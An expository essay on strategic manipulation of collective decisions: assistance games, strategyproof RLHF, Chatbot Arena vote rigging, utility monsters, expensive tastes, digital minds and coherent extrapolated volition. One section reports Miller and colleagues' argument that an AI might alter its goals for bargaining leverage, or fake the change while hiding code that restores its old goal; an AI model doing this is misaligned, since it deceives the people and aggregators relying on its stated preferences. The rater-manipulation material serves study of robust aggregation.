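These theorems became relevant to AI research when it moved from one user to several. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first and learns from their behaviour. The person benefits from teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences. Each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot estimates their rewards and maximises an aggregate such as the sum. Each person still wants the robot to serve them alone, so they may have reason to mislead it.

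If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later, Gibbard's results apply, so the only deterministic methods that leave everyone with a best strategy whatever the others do are dictatorships and methods that restrict the robot to two courses of action. Fickinger and colleagues also tested a common learning method in a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features that people might value. Two people each showed the robot a path, and the robot inferred one reward function from both paths and acted on it. The second person valued two of the features, at 0.9 and 1. When the first person valued only the feature worth 0.9 to the second, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. But when the first person valued only the feature that the second didn't value, a program found a misleading path that served the second person better than an honest one.

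The trick works because the learning method is designed to match the average of the demonstrations. If Ann wants ten minutes of fast driving and Bob's demonstration contains none, she can demonstrate twenty and bring the average to ten.

Fickinger and colleagues then looked for situations in which people must give up a lot of reward to lie. In their "bandit apprentice" game, people repeatedly choose between actions and receive the rewards themselves, while the robot sees only their choices. Suppose each person takes *T* turns. The robot counts the action each person chose most often as their vote, then acts once on the result. To change her vote, Ann must give up her favourite action on about half of her turns. If she loses at least *ε* each time, and the robot's action is worth at most *C* to her, she cannot gain by lying once *T* is above 2*C*/*ε*. With *C* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, this means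 she cannot gain by lying if she takes more than 20 turns.

That is a lot of human work for one action by a robot. At the other extreme, an AI system might learn from a few examples and then act millions of times, so lying takes little effort and can benefit the liar for years.

In a follow-up, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call a setting "collegial" when people earn enough of their reward through their own work. They apply the idea to Tay, whose users exaggerated what they wanted, and suggest that users would behave more normally if their demonstrations had real consequences. That seems doubtful for pranksters who enjoyed writing the messages. The two papers also give different figures for how much real consequences reduce manipulation when three people vote on three options and their own actions matter as much as the robot's. In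 the original, one ninth of possible preferences stop being open to manipulation, whereas in the follow-up the manipulable share falls from one third to one ninth, which is twice the reduction.

Even when people demonstrate honestly, a robot that sees only their favourite actions can't tell how much they would mind another. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. This encourages people to choose actions in order of preference, revealing a full ranking. With *M* possible actions, the highest possible total reward can still exceed what the robot achieves by a factor on the order of √(*M* log *M*). This guarantee assumes that each person's rewards add up to the same amount.

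### Raters who want to steer a model

In RLHF, the people who compare answers may also care how the trained model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats them as strategic agents once they understand how their judgments will be combined. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what such raters could do. In its model, each of *k* raters values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Raters choose between the answers in fixed pairs, and the more they prefer an answer, the more reliably they choose it. The algorithm estimates their weights from these choices and trains a model to produce the answers with the highest average value. A dishonest rater chooses as if her weights were different.

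Suppose the two features are detail and humour. Answer X has half a unit of each, and Y has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about humour. X is worth ½ to each of them, for a total of 1, and Y is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second, so X wins. Then the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail. On her false weights X is worth 0 to her, so its total falls to ½. Y's total is still ¾, so Y wins, and the first rater's true utility is ¾ instead of ½.

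Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to prove that Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the total, isn't strategyproof. In a variant of the example, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximise the utility of whoever is worst off. The second rater now values both features equally, at ½ each. X gives both raters ½, while Y gives the first ¾ and the second only ⅜, so X should win. But when the first rater lies, X seems to give her nothing, so the method chooses Y.

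In the worst case, one liar can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose all the other raters want detail, and one answer has a lot of it. A second answer has none, but it has a trace of something the liar values and a great deal of a feature nobody values. If she claims to care about that feature as much as all the others together care about detail, the second answer can win, which gains her almost nothing while costing the others everything they wanted. The example depends on letting one rater claim to care as much as the whole group, so a tighter limit on each rater's weights would weaken it. But such a limit would also prevent people who really do feel that strongly from saying so.

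Making the method strategyproof can also sacrifice much of the value it could deliver. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value, where *k* is the number of raters. Suppose every rater has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and all share the same second choice, worth just under 1, while every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice would give an average of nearly 1, but any one rater's favourite gives only about 1/*k*. If we treat the answers as candidates in an election, Gibbard's theorem implies that a strategyproof method must mix dictatorships, in which one rater decides, with votes between two answers fixed in advance. The dictatorships never pick the shared second choice, and if there are many answers, the fixed pairs will usually not include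 it. With 100 raters, the model may deliver only about 1% of the best possible value, however much data they provide.

To do better, the paper adds an assumption and proposes an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their choices, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters.
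3. Value each possible model by the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the model with the highest value on that cautious estimate.

If three raters give humour weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays 2 even if the third rater claims 500. She could lower it by pretending to dislike humour, but she wants more humour. This also assumes that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. Each feature is then a separate choice between more and less, so taking the median works much like a majority vote between two options. If being funnier made answers less detailed, a rater might gain by lying about one to get more of the other.

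If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a rater may gain a little by lying. The bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it, provided that they cover the ways the model could behave. The bound on the loss from using medians instead of averages also shrinks as more raters take part, but this second bound relies on the median approaching the average, which need not happen in a lopsided population. If 60% of raters give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the average is +1 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would then remove humour even though the total weight is positive.

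### Payments and votes on single questions

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) still maximise a sum of utilities, but charge for influence. They imagine several groups, such as hospitals in one city, paying for one shared language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores possible answers. The provider maximises the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving the model too far from where it started. Without charges, a group that places some value on every answer, but doesn't value them all equally, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. When a version of VCG sets the charges, each group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly.

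In experiments with Llama-2 7B, a language model, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group that overstated its size or made its preferences look more extreme got a model it liked better, but the charges rose enough to make honesty the better choice. A second task, on summaries, gave the same result. The tests used reward models in place of people and covered only two simple ways of lying. Computing the charges exactly requires one extra training run per group, to find what model the others would have got without it. Sun and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as stopping those runs early, but these can make some charges negative.

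Charging people may suit hospitals that are already splitting a bill. It is hard to imagine charging the general public, or raters whom the developer pays, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG when a planner pays people and wants to learn their true costs. Raters could also be rewarded with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for weights that give a worker more long-term influence or payment for truthful feedback. An earlier scheme of this kind shifted weight towards the most accurate rater. That makes sense when one answer is correct, but it is unclear what accuracy would mean when Ann and Bob want different things.

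Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each question that the model will face as a separate vote between two answers. They count only which answer people prefer, and use neither medians nor money. If each person's total welfare is the sum of what they get from the separate questions, nobody can gain by lying. In one version, a randomly drawn person decides each question, and a single model can reproduce this on average by answering with the right probabilities.

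Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without recording who made them, is also equivalent to asking a random rater each time. It is even strategyproof, provided that raters choose without error and the training questions match those the model will later face. The earlier finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues seems to conflict with this, but it concerns methods that estimate each rater's intensities and then choose the best model for the group. The newer result applies to a model that keeps choosing between answers at random, with the probabilities it learned from the pooled choices, not to one that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

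Drawing a person at random also ignores intensity, so if most people slightly prefer one answer and a few would suffer badly from it, the person drawn will usually choose it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit relative to the best total. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. In the language model data, from 2,387 people, some were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this was also true under ordinary RLHF and under the model that maximised the total. The designer must also set each person's chance of being drawn, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF designers already do this when they choose raters.

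### What raters do in practice

The theorems show that raters could gain by lying, not that they do. Lying is a clear concern on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, because developers care about the resulting ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated people who vote to promote one model regardless of the answers. If the site draws two of *K* models at random, a given model appears in only 2/*K* of the comparisons, or 2% with 100 models, so someone who votes dishonestly only in those comparisons has few chances to help it. But the site calculates all the ratings together, so votes between two other models also affect the favoured model's rank. In the simulations, rigging those votes as well was more effective than rigging only the comparisons with the favoured model.

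The study is a self-described proof of concept, so it is evidence that people can influence the ranking with false votes, but not of how often they do. Still, lying is attractive on the site because a false vote takes almost no effort and people with a stake in the ranking can vote. A paid rater who judges answers for a company and never uses the model has much less reason to lie.

Such a rater may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. Using two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A strategyproof rule can't help someone report a preference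 they don't have, and it doesn't guarantee honesty from people who do have preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people sometimes misreported even though the truth was their best strategy, perhaps because they didn't understand the rule.

Even when everyone understands the rule and has firm preferences, strategyproofness only gives them a reason to report those preferences truthfully, however they came to have them. If Ann really comes to hate moderate speed as much as slow, her score of 0 for B is honest, and A wins. Under VCG she would still owe $0.60, but she would gladly pay it because fast driving is now worth a full point more to her than moderate speed.

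## Becoming someone who counts for more (from 1974)

Ann can get her way by honestly hating moderate speed because the car adds up utilities, and stronger preferences count for more in the sum wherever they come from. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case, utility monsters that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising total utility would apparently require sacrificing all of us "in the monster's maw", which he thought unacceptable.

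Nozick answered that morality includes side constraints, which limit what we may do to a person however much others would gain. Each of us has a separate life, so a gain to one person doesn't make up for a sacrifice by another. He found it harder to say what we owe to animals. If people always gain more from killing an animal than the animal loses, then maximising total utility permits almost every such killing, which makes people the utility monsters. *Humans are utility monsters*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that philosophers who find the monster repugnant already live as one, since nobody counts the squirrels' losses when planning a dam.

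Side constraints would stop an AI from killing people to please a monster, but they give it less guidance when it has to divide something nobody owns yet. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a being that gains more from public aid or natural resources may have a stronger claim to them, even if nobody violates anyone's rights. Choosing the speed of a shared car is a similar problem, because every speed has a drawback for somebody.

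### Can there be a utility monster?

Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in 1984 that we can't imagine a utility monster (quoted in Barta 2024, *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*). Its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of anyone we know, so it would compare to the best human life roughly as our lives compare to an oyster's. Parfit thought this cast doubt on the example's force.

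But a much more ordinary being could take nearly everything. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a resource among ten people to maximise their total utility, and each person gets √*x* units of utility from *x* units of the resource. The AI gives them 10 units each, and each person's utility is about 3.2. Now add an eleventh being who gets half a unit of utility from every unit of the resource, however much it already has. A person's first unit is worth 1 to them and would be worth only 0.5 to the newcomer, so the person gets it. A person's second unit is worth only about 0.4 to them, so the newcomer gets it. The ten people end up with 1 unit each and the newcomer with 90. Each person's utility has fallen from 3.2 to 1, while the newcomer's is 45, which is high but imaginable. Barta describes monsters of this kind, which get nothing until other people have had a little and then get all the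 rest.

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, shares Parfit's doubt about extremely good lives. It would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred more or instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years aren't worth twice as much as fifty. But suffering has no such limit, so Chappell imagines a monster that can't die and is in agony at every moment. We have a great pile of unowned resources, and anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. He thinks we should give the monster all of them. With less confidence, he also defends taking resources from people who will die without them, if there will be no future generations anyway.

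If he is right, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's, and something else must explain our reaction to Nozick's case. Chappell suggests that perhaps we picture a being whose welfare has an upper limit, in which case feeding people to it wouldn't maximise utility. Or perhaps we think that benefits matter more when they go to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Chappell notes that prioritarians may face a similar problem with what Theron Pummer calls the Priority Monster, a being so badly off that giving it even the slightest relief justifies great harm to everyone else.

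Chappell makes a good case that Nozick's example is less damaging to utilitarianism than it looks. But he takes the monster's suffering as given, while an AI that followed his advice would have to deal with people who can affect how much they suffer. If relieving agony comes before almost everything else, someone who can make themselves suffer whenever they don't get what they want has a very strong claim to getting it.

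A more technical reply is that a being is a utility monster only relative to some way of comparing its utilities with ours, and utility theory doesn't supply one. Barta quotes a 1995 article in which Hausman argues that differences in utility are arbitrary, so the monster is impossible if we have only rankings, and using numbers doesn't make it possible. Barta answers that we might build artificial minds that outsiders can inspect, and that we often have to act as though we could compare people's utilities anyway.

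The second answer is better. An AI that adds up utilities already has a scale, and whoever scores highest on it gets the most. The monsters are billionaires if the scale is willingness to pay, or people with very fine senses if it is Edgeworth's barely noticeable steps. The zero-one rule prevents anyone from being an enormous monster, but Ann still gained under it by changing a single score.

### Expensive tastes

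Most people can acquire tastes that cost more to satisfy, even though they can't turn themselves into Nozick's monster. Arrow gave the standard example in 1973, in a discussion of John Rawls's theory of justice. One person is content with water and soy flour, while another is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before the nineteenth-century vine blight. Satisfying them equally would require giving the second person far more.

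Acquiring expensive tastes gets you more money if the AI wants everyone to be equally satisfied, but not if it wants to maximise total satisfaction. Suppose it has $60 to divide between two people who each get one unit of satisfaction per dollar. To satisfy them equally, it gives them $30 each. Then one of them acquires tastes that are twice as expensive, so he needs $2 for each unit. To make the two equal again, the AI has to give him $40 and the other person $20. An AI that maximised total satisfaction would give the whole $60 to the person with cheap tastes, because each dollar does more for her. It would favour anyone who, like Nozick's monster, gets a lot of satisfaction out of every dollar.

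In 1981, Ronald Dworkin used the example of expensive tastes to argue against equal satisfaction as an ideal. He imagined a man named Louis who is as satisfied as everyone else and then sets out to cultivate expensive tastes. Keeping him equally satisfied would now require giving him a bigger share, which few people think he deserves. Dworkin proposed equalizing resources instead, through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount to bid. Louis can buy claret, but its price reflects how much others want the same resources, and he has less left for everything else. Dworkin made an exception for cravings a person wishes they didn't have, which he treated more like a disability.

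G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that this treats unlucky people as if they had chosen their tastes. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which he can't afford. Cohen thought Paul has a claim to help if he couldn't have avoided this taste and can't get rid of it now. Louis has no such claim, because he could have avoided his expensive taste. In a later essay, Cohen also accepted claims to help with some tastes that people cultivate because they judge the thing worthwhile, since we can't reasonably expect them not to act on that judgment.

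Cohen's view seems fairer, because people rarely choose what they love, but it is much harder for an AI to apply than Dworkin's auction, which doesn't need anyone's life history. To apply Cohen's test, the AI would have to know how Paul came to love photography and whether he could have done otherwise, and Louis would have every reason to tell the same story as Paul.

### People who learn to want little

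People can also come to want less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences, and asked why a just society should go by what people want if their wants have adjusted to what was possible for them.

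Unlike Louis, Bob and Ann can come to count for less or more in a sum of preferences without planning to. Bob counts for less if he gives up hope of a quiet street and stops minding the traffic. If Ann meanwhile gets used to having her way and minds delays more, the gap between them grows.

Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, which form without the person noticing, from deliberate efforts to shape one's own character, such as a Stoic's training to want only what he can get. Of the two, he thought only adaptive preferences compromised a person's autonomy.

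Elster's view conflicts with the usual verdict on expensive tastes. Louis loses his claim because he changed his tastes on purpose, but Elster trusts deliberate changes more than unnoticed ones. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Dworkin and Cohen ask who should pay for a preference, while Elster asks whether it is the person's own. But an AI that measures preferences has to answer both questions with one number. If it discounted both deliberate and unnoticed changes, it would ignore most of what people want.

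### When it pays to change

Suppose Ann's present utility function is *u*, and an AI chooses the outcome *f*(*v*) if it correctly reads her preferences as *v*, with everyone else's staying the same. By her present preferences, Ann gains from really changing to *v* if

*u*(*f*(*v*)) − *u*(*f*(*u*)) > *c*,

where *c* is what the change costs her. In the example with three speeds, coming to hate moderate speed gets her an outcome worth 0.4 more by her old preferences, so she gains if the change costs her less than that. No test of honesty can detect it, because she isn't lying.

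To change her preferences, she has to make an effort and accept anything she will later do, or fail to enjoy, because of the new ones. That may be a lot to accept for a single trip. But if the same change decides 500 trips, she gains 200 units for one effort. She may not even have to work on her feelings, since taking a job that docks her pay whenever she is late would make a slower car actually cost her more.

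A strategyproof rule also removes this incentive. Changing her preferences would get Ann the same outcome as pretending to have changed them, so if no false report can get her something she now prefers, no real change can either. For example, VCG would charge her more for the faster car than the gain is worth to her today, so she has no reason to start changing.

Changing yourself also carries a risk that lying doesn't. Suppose Bob responds by really coming to like moderate speed as much as slow speed, so the car drives at moderate speed again. Ann would still be fairly comfortable if she had only pretended to hate that speed, but because she really changed, she hates the whole ride.

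Louis has a similar problem. With his new tastes, $40 buys him only 20 units of satisfaction, whereas $30 used to buy him 30. So if satisfaction is all he wants, his plan fails. Dworkin supposed that Louis wants something else, such as a life he considers better. Changing yourself makes more sense when the AI chooses an outcome directly than when it hands out money, because you would spend the money on your new tastes.

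The economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a general result about such changes in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting the preferences a player acts on, some amount of distortion raises the player's actual payoff because of how others respond.

A simple market shows why. Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and its price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. Normally each firm sells 4 units at $4 and earns $16. Suppose one owner comes to love selling for its own sake, and acts as if every unit earned her an extra $3. If her rival knows this, he expects her to sell more and cuts his own sales to 3 units. She then sells 6 units at $3 each and earns $18 in actual profit. If he doesn't know, he keeps selling 4 units, and she sells 5.5 at $2.50 each and earns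 only $13.75. If both owners come to love selling this much, each earns $10.

When the distortion is small, choosing slightly wrong quantities does little harm. If she valued each unit at only 30 cents extra, she would lose about 2 cents when her rival didn't know, but gain 38 cents when he did. Heifetz and colleagues, who were interested in evolution, concluded that competition won't necessarily eliminate people who act on distorted preferences. They also showed that distortions can survive when others observe preferences only imperfectly. In the car example, the AI is in the position of the rival who knows. The better it reads people's preferences, the more reliably it responds to a change in them.

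### AI systems that alter their own goals

People can seldom decide to hate something, but an AI system might be able to edit its own preferences and show others the code. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI would sometimes want to do this. That seems puzzling, because an AI that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it leads to. It could apparently do at least as well by keeping its old goal and acting in whatever way produces the most paperclips.

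Miller and colleagues answer that others may respond to an agent's goal as well as its behaviour. Suppose two agents will receive $100 if they can agree on how to split it, and nothing otherwise. If one has visibly altered itself so that it can't bear to get less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have done this, neither gets anything. The strategy therefore works only if others can at least partly observe the AI's preferences and the AI cares how they treat it. An AI system whose preferences feed into a collective decision could easily meet both conditions.

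The AI would do even better to fake the change. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and suggest that an AI might really change its goal while hiding a program that later restores the old one. An aggregator could then examine a participant's preferences at the moment of decision, find them genuine, and commit resources for years to something the participant no longer wants a week later.

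An AI that keeps altering itself may also reach an outcome it originally wanted to avoid. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They accept, because the extra thumbtacks are worth it under their new preferences. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips, although each of the two changes it agreed to looked good at the time. It could have protected itself by resolving, at the first change, never to accept another that its original goal would reject.

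The paper also predicts that if competition is fierce enough, AIs would give up almost everything they originally cared about in order to influence each other. It relies on small games and stories rather than experiments, so it shows how an AI could gain by altering itself, but not how often that would happen. To gain this way, an AI must also be able to rewrite its own goals reliably and prove to others that it has done so.

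### Digital minds

Designers could also create minds that gain a great deal from the start. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its interests matter more than a human's because of its higher moral status. They mainly discuss super-beneficiaries, and list nine ways in which a digital mind might come to have a superhuman claim. One is rapid copying, which adds more minds. The others concern what each mind can get from its resources:

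- It may be cheap to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would run ten digital minds for a year.
- On faster hardware, it could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- Its pleasures need not fade through boredom or habit, and it could spend less time in pain.
- It might feel pleasures stronger than any human can. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, while no single meal matters that much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures.
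- It could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist.
- It could have extremely strong preferences.
- It could have more of the goods that some philosophers value for their own sake, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.
- It could be much larger or smaller than a human mind. It would be a coincidence if human size happened to yield the most welfare for the cost.

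These ways affect an AI's decisions differently. A mind whose only wish is that fourteen stars exist is already satisfied, so it doesn't compete with Ann and Bob. It matters if the AI is choosing which minds to create, because creating it adds satisfaction while using almost no resources. A mind with extremely strong preferences about the speed of traffic would compete with them directly.

Shulman and Bostrom find strong preferences the hardest case to define, because utility has no fixed scale for comparing one agent's preferences with another's. Scaling utilities so that every agent has an equal say would mostly prevent agents from gaining weight by having stronger preferences. But it might count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind, and it ignores the signs of emotion that we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. It also gives powerful agents no more weight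 than weak ones, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate. Weighting agents by bargaining power would solve that last problem, but it comes close to "might makes right".

Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single mind that outweighs humanity with a population that does, by counting rapid copying among the ways to make a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters because a limit on each mind's weight would help against the single mind but not against the population.

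Experts seem to expect digital welfare to come more from large numbers of minds than from individual minds with enormous capacities for welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. Their median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents also estimated what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but the mean was 23.1% because some respondents expected these minds to dominate.

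Sceptical respondents saw little commercial reason to build such minds and doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power. Some thought that having a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare might not mean anything, which is close to Hausman's objection. Others replied that a mind without biological limits has no obvious upper limit on its welfare, and that utilitarians might create super-beneficiaries on purpose. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. The answers are informed guesses about something nobody has observed, and the respondents' reasons are more useful than their percentages.

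We could decide not to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom note that this is easy to defend if we have duties only to people who already exist, but then we would also have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Once super-beneficiaries exist, we could give humans special privileges, as states favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this would resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. Favouring members of our own communities would not help either, because a digital assistant might be closer to us than a human stranger.

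Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. Suppose humans get 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, humans might also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves. But the arrangement would be hard to sustain once humans are a small and slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it, but they ask whether it is right to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent. If an AI counted the new minds' preferences, their designers could also decide much of the result.

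### Discounts, budgets and caps

One remedy is to discount preferences that people have changed on purpose. This would stop Ann if the AI knew why she had changed. But people also deliberately change their preferences for good reasons. Someone might read about factory farms in order to take animal suffering more seriously, and few would want an AI to ignore the stronger preferences that result. The AI would also have to decide how to treat Ann's new job, which she may have taken for the salary, for the effect on the car, or for both.

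A related idea is to treat preferences as debts. A commenter on *Humans are utility monsters* attributes this "moral ledger" to the philosopher Peter Singer. Paying a debt is good, but taking on a new one just to pay it off is not. On this view, we needn't create beings that are easy to please. The ledger doesn't deter Ann, though, because once she has her new preference, the AI still owes her. According to the commenter, Singer rejected the view because it implies that voluntary human extinction would be a good outcome.

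The AI could instead hold people responsible for their tastes, as in Dworkin's auction. Everyone might get 100 points to spend across many decisions. If Ann comes to care twice as much about speed, she can spend more on it, but she has fewer points left for everything else. The AI doesn't need to know why she changed. This seems the most practical remedy when the same people share many decisions. It wouldn't make people honest, since they would still gain by saving their points for close votes. It would also be hard on someone like Paul, or a man in chronic pain who needs many decisions to go his way through no fault of his own.

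A cap on each person's weight is the simplest protection against a utility monster. *Destroying the Utility Monster*, a forum post, proposes scaling each individual's utilities so that the positive ones add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. One being could then never outweigh a million people who each had a substantial amount at stake. But the AI would also have to withhold most of what Chappell thinks we should give his tortured monster.

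The cap doesn't stop smaller changes, such as Ann's from 0.6 to 0. It also favours people who care about only one thing. If Ann cares equally about ten matters, each gets 0.1, while someone obsessed with speed can put the full 1 on it. If the other nine matters are likely to go her way anyway, Ann has a reason to become obsessed too. Because the cap applies to each individual, a digital mind that has reached it could still count for more by becoming two.

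## Copying oneself to gain weight in coherent extrapolated volition (from 2004)

A mind that can copy itself can get round any limit on how much one individual counts. This would matter most for an AI that gave everyone a say in the whole future of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed such an AI. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that hoped to create a superintelligent AI and needed a good goal to give it.

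### What the AI extrapolates

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies this idea to everybody and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if four things were different:

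- They knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster, and so noticed better ways of getting what they want.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him, and he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the murder would horrify Fred once his hatred had faded, the AI shouldn't count his wish to commit it.
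- They had grown up further together. People change one another's minds, so the AI shouldn't predict what each of them would become in isolation.

These predictions get less reliable the further they go. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to track how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is (its spread), how much it contradicts itself (its muddle), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now (its distance).

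The AI then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence. It grows with the number of people who share a wish and with how strongly they hold it, and it shrinks when others oppose the wish, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. Ann and Bob might agree that the AI should prevent a war but disagree about the speed of the car, in which case it should leave the car alone.

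Extrapolation gives some protection against people who change their own preferences. If Ann has trained herself to hate moderate speed, the AI can check whether she would still hate it if she knew more and were the person she wishes to be. But extrapolation doesn't prevent Ann from gaining weight by making copies of herself.

Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when he published them. He worried that if every large change needed broad agreement, humanity might never get rid of the programmers' first version. He saw CEV mainly as a starting point, an AI that works out what humanity would want an AI to do and can then replace itself with one that does it. But the first round still has to count some people's wishes, and whoever dominates that round can decide what replaces it.

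### A rule that nobody needs to fight over

A programmer who could write his own morality into a superintelligent AI would have enormous power over everyone else, and other groups would have good reason to stop him or build one first. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that people with opposed values could accept in advance. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were competent and sincerely afraid of making a mistake, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing such an AI. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't do it. Their best advice, which Yudkowsky decided to take himself, is to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the calculation.

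Yudkowsky disliked giving more weight to wise or kind people, because programmers who define wisdom and kindness are taking over the world by proxy. He also refused to write in a bill of rights, guessing that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The programmers could switch the AI off before its final start, perhaps after a trusted person (the "Last Judge") had looked at the predicted outcome, but they could not edit that outcome. Even starting again gives them some control, so he would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

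If 80% of humanity remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky accepted that he couldn't rule this out without deciding the outcome himself.

### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

The 2004 paper starts from the people alive today and lets them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. If we ought to count animals' wishes, our extrapolated selves will realise this and add them. But if we mistakenly add animals at the start, we may be unable to undo it. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. People who don't care about animals would object to giving animals a share, and those who do care can use their own influence to protect them. He expects that a small, determined minority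 could succeed, since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI.

The risks of a permanent mistake and of strange wishes would equally justify counting only the people who contributed to the project. Everyone else might want something horrible, and the contributors' extrapolated selves could include them if that was right. Yudkowsky draws the line at living humans because people outside the project can support it, tolerate it or get angry about it, while animals and the dead can't. If the AI leaves out the physicist Leo Szilard, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can include him later if they think it fair.

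That argument doesn't cover everyone in the extrapolation base. Young children, and tribes that have never heard of AI, can't protest against the project any more than a pig can. Yudkowsky includes them because they will live in the resulting future, because their relatives might take offence, and because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead. The first reason also applies to many animals.

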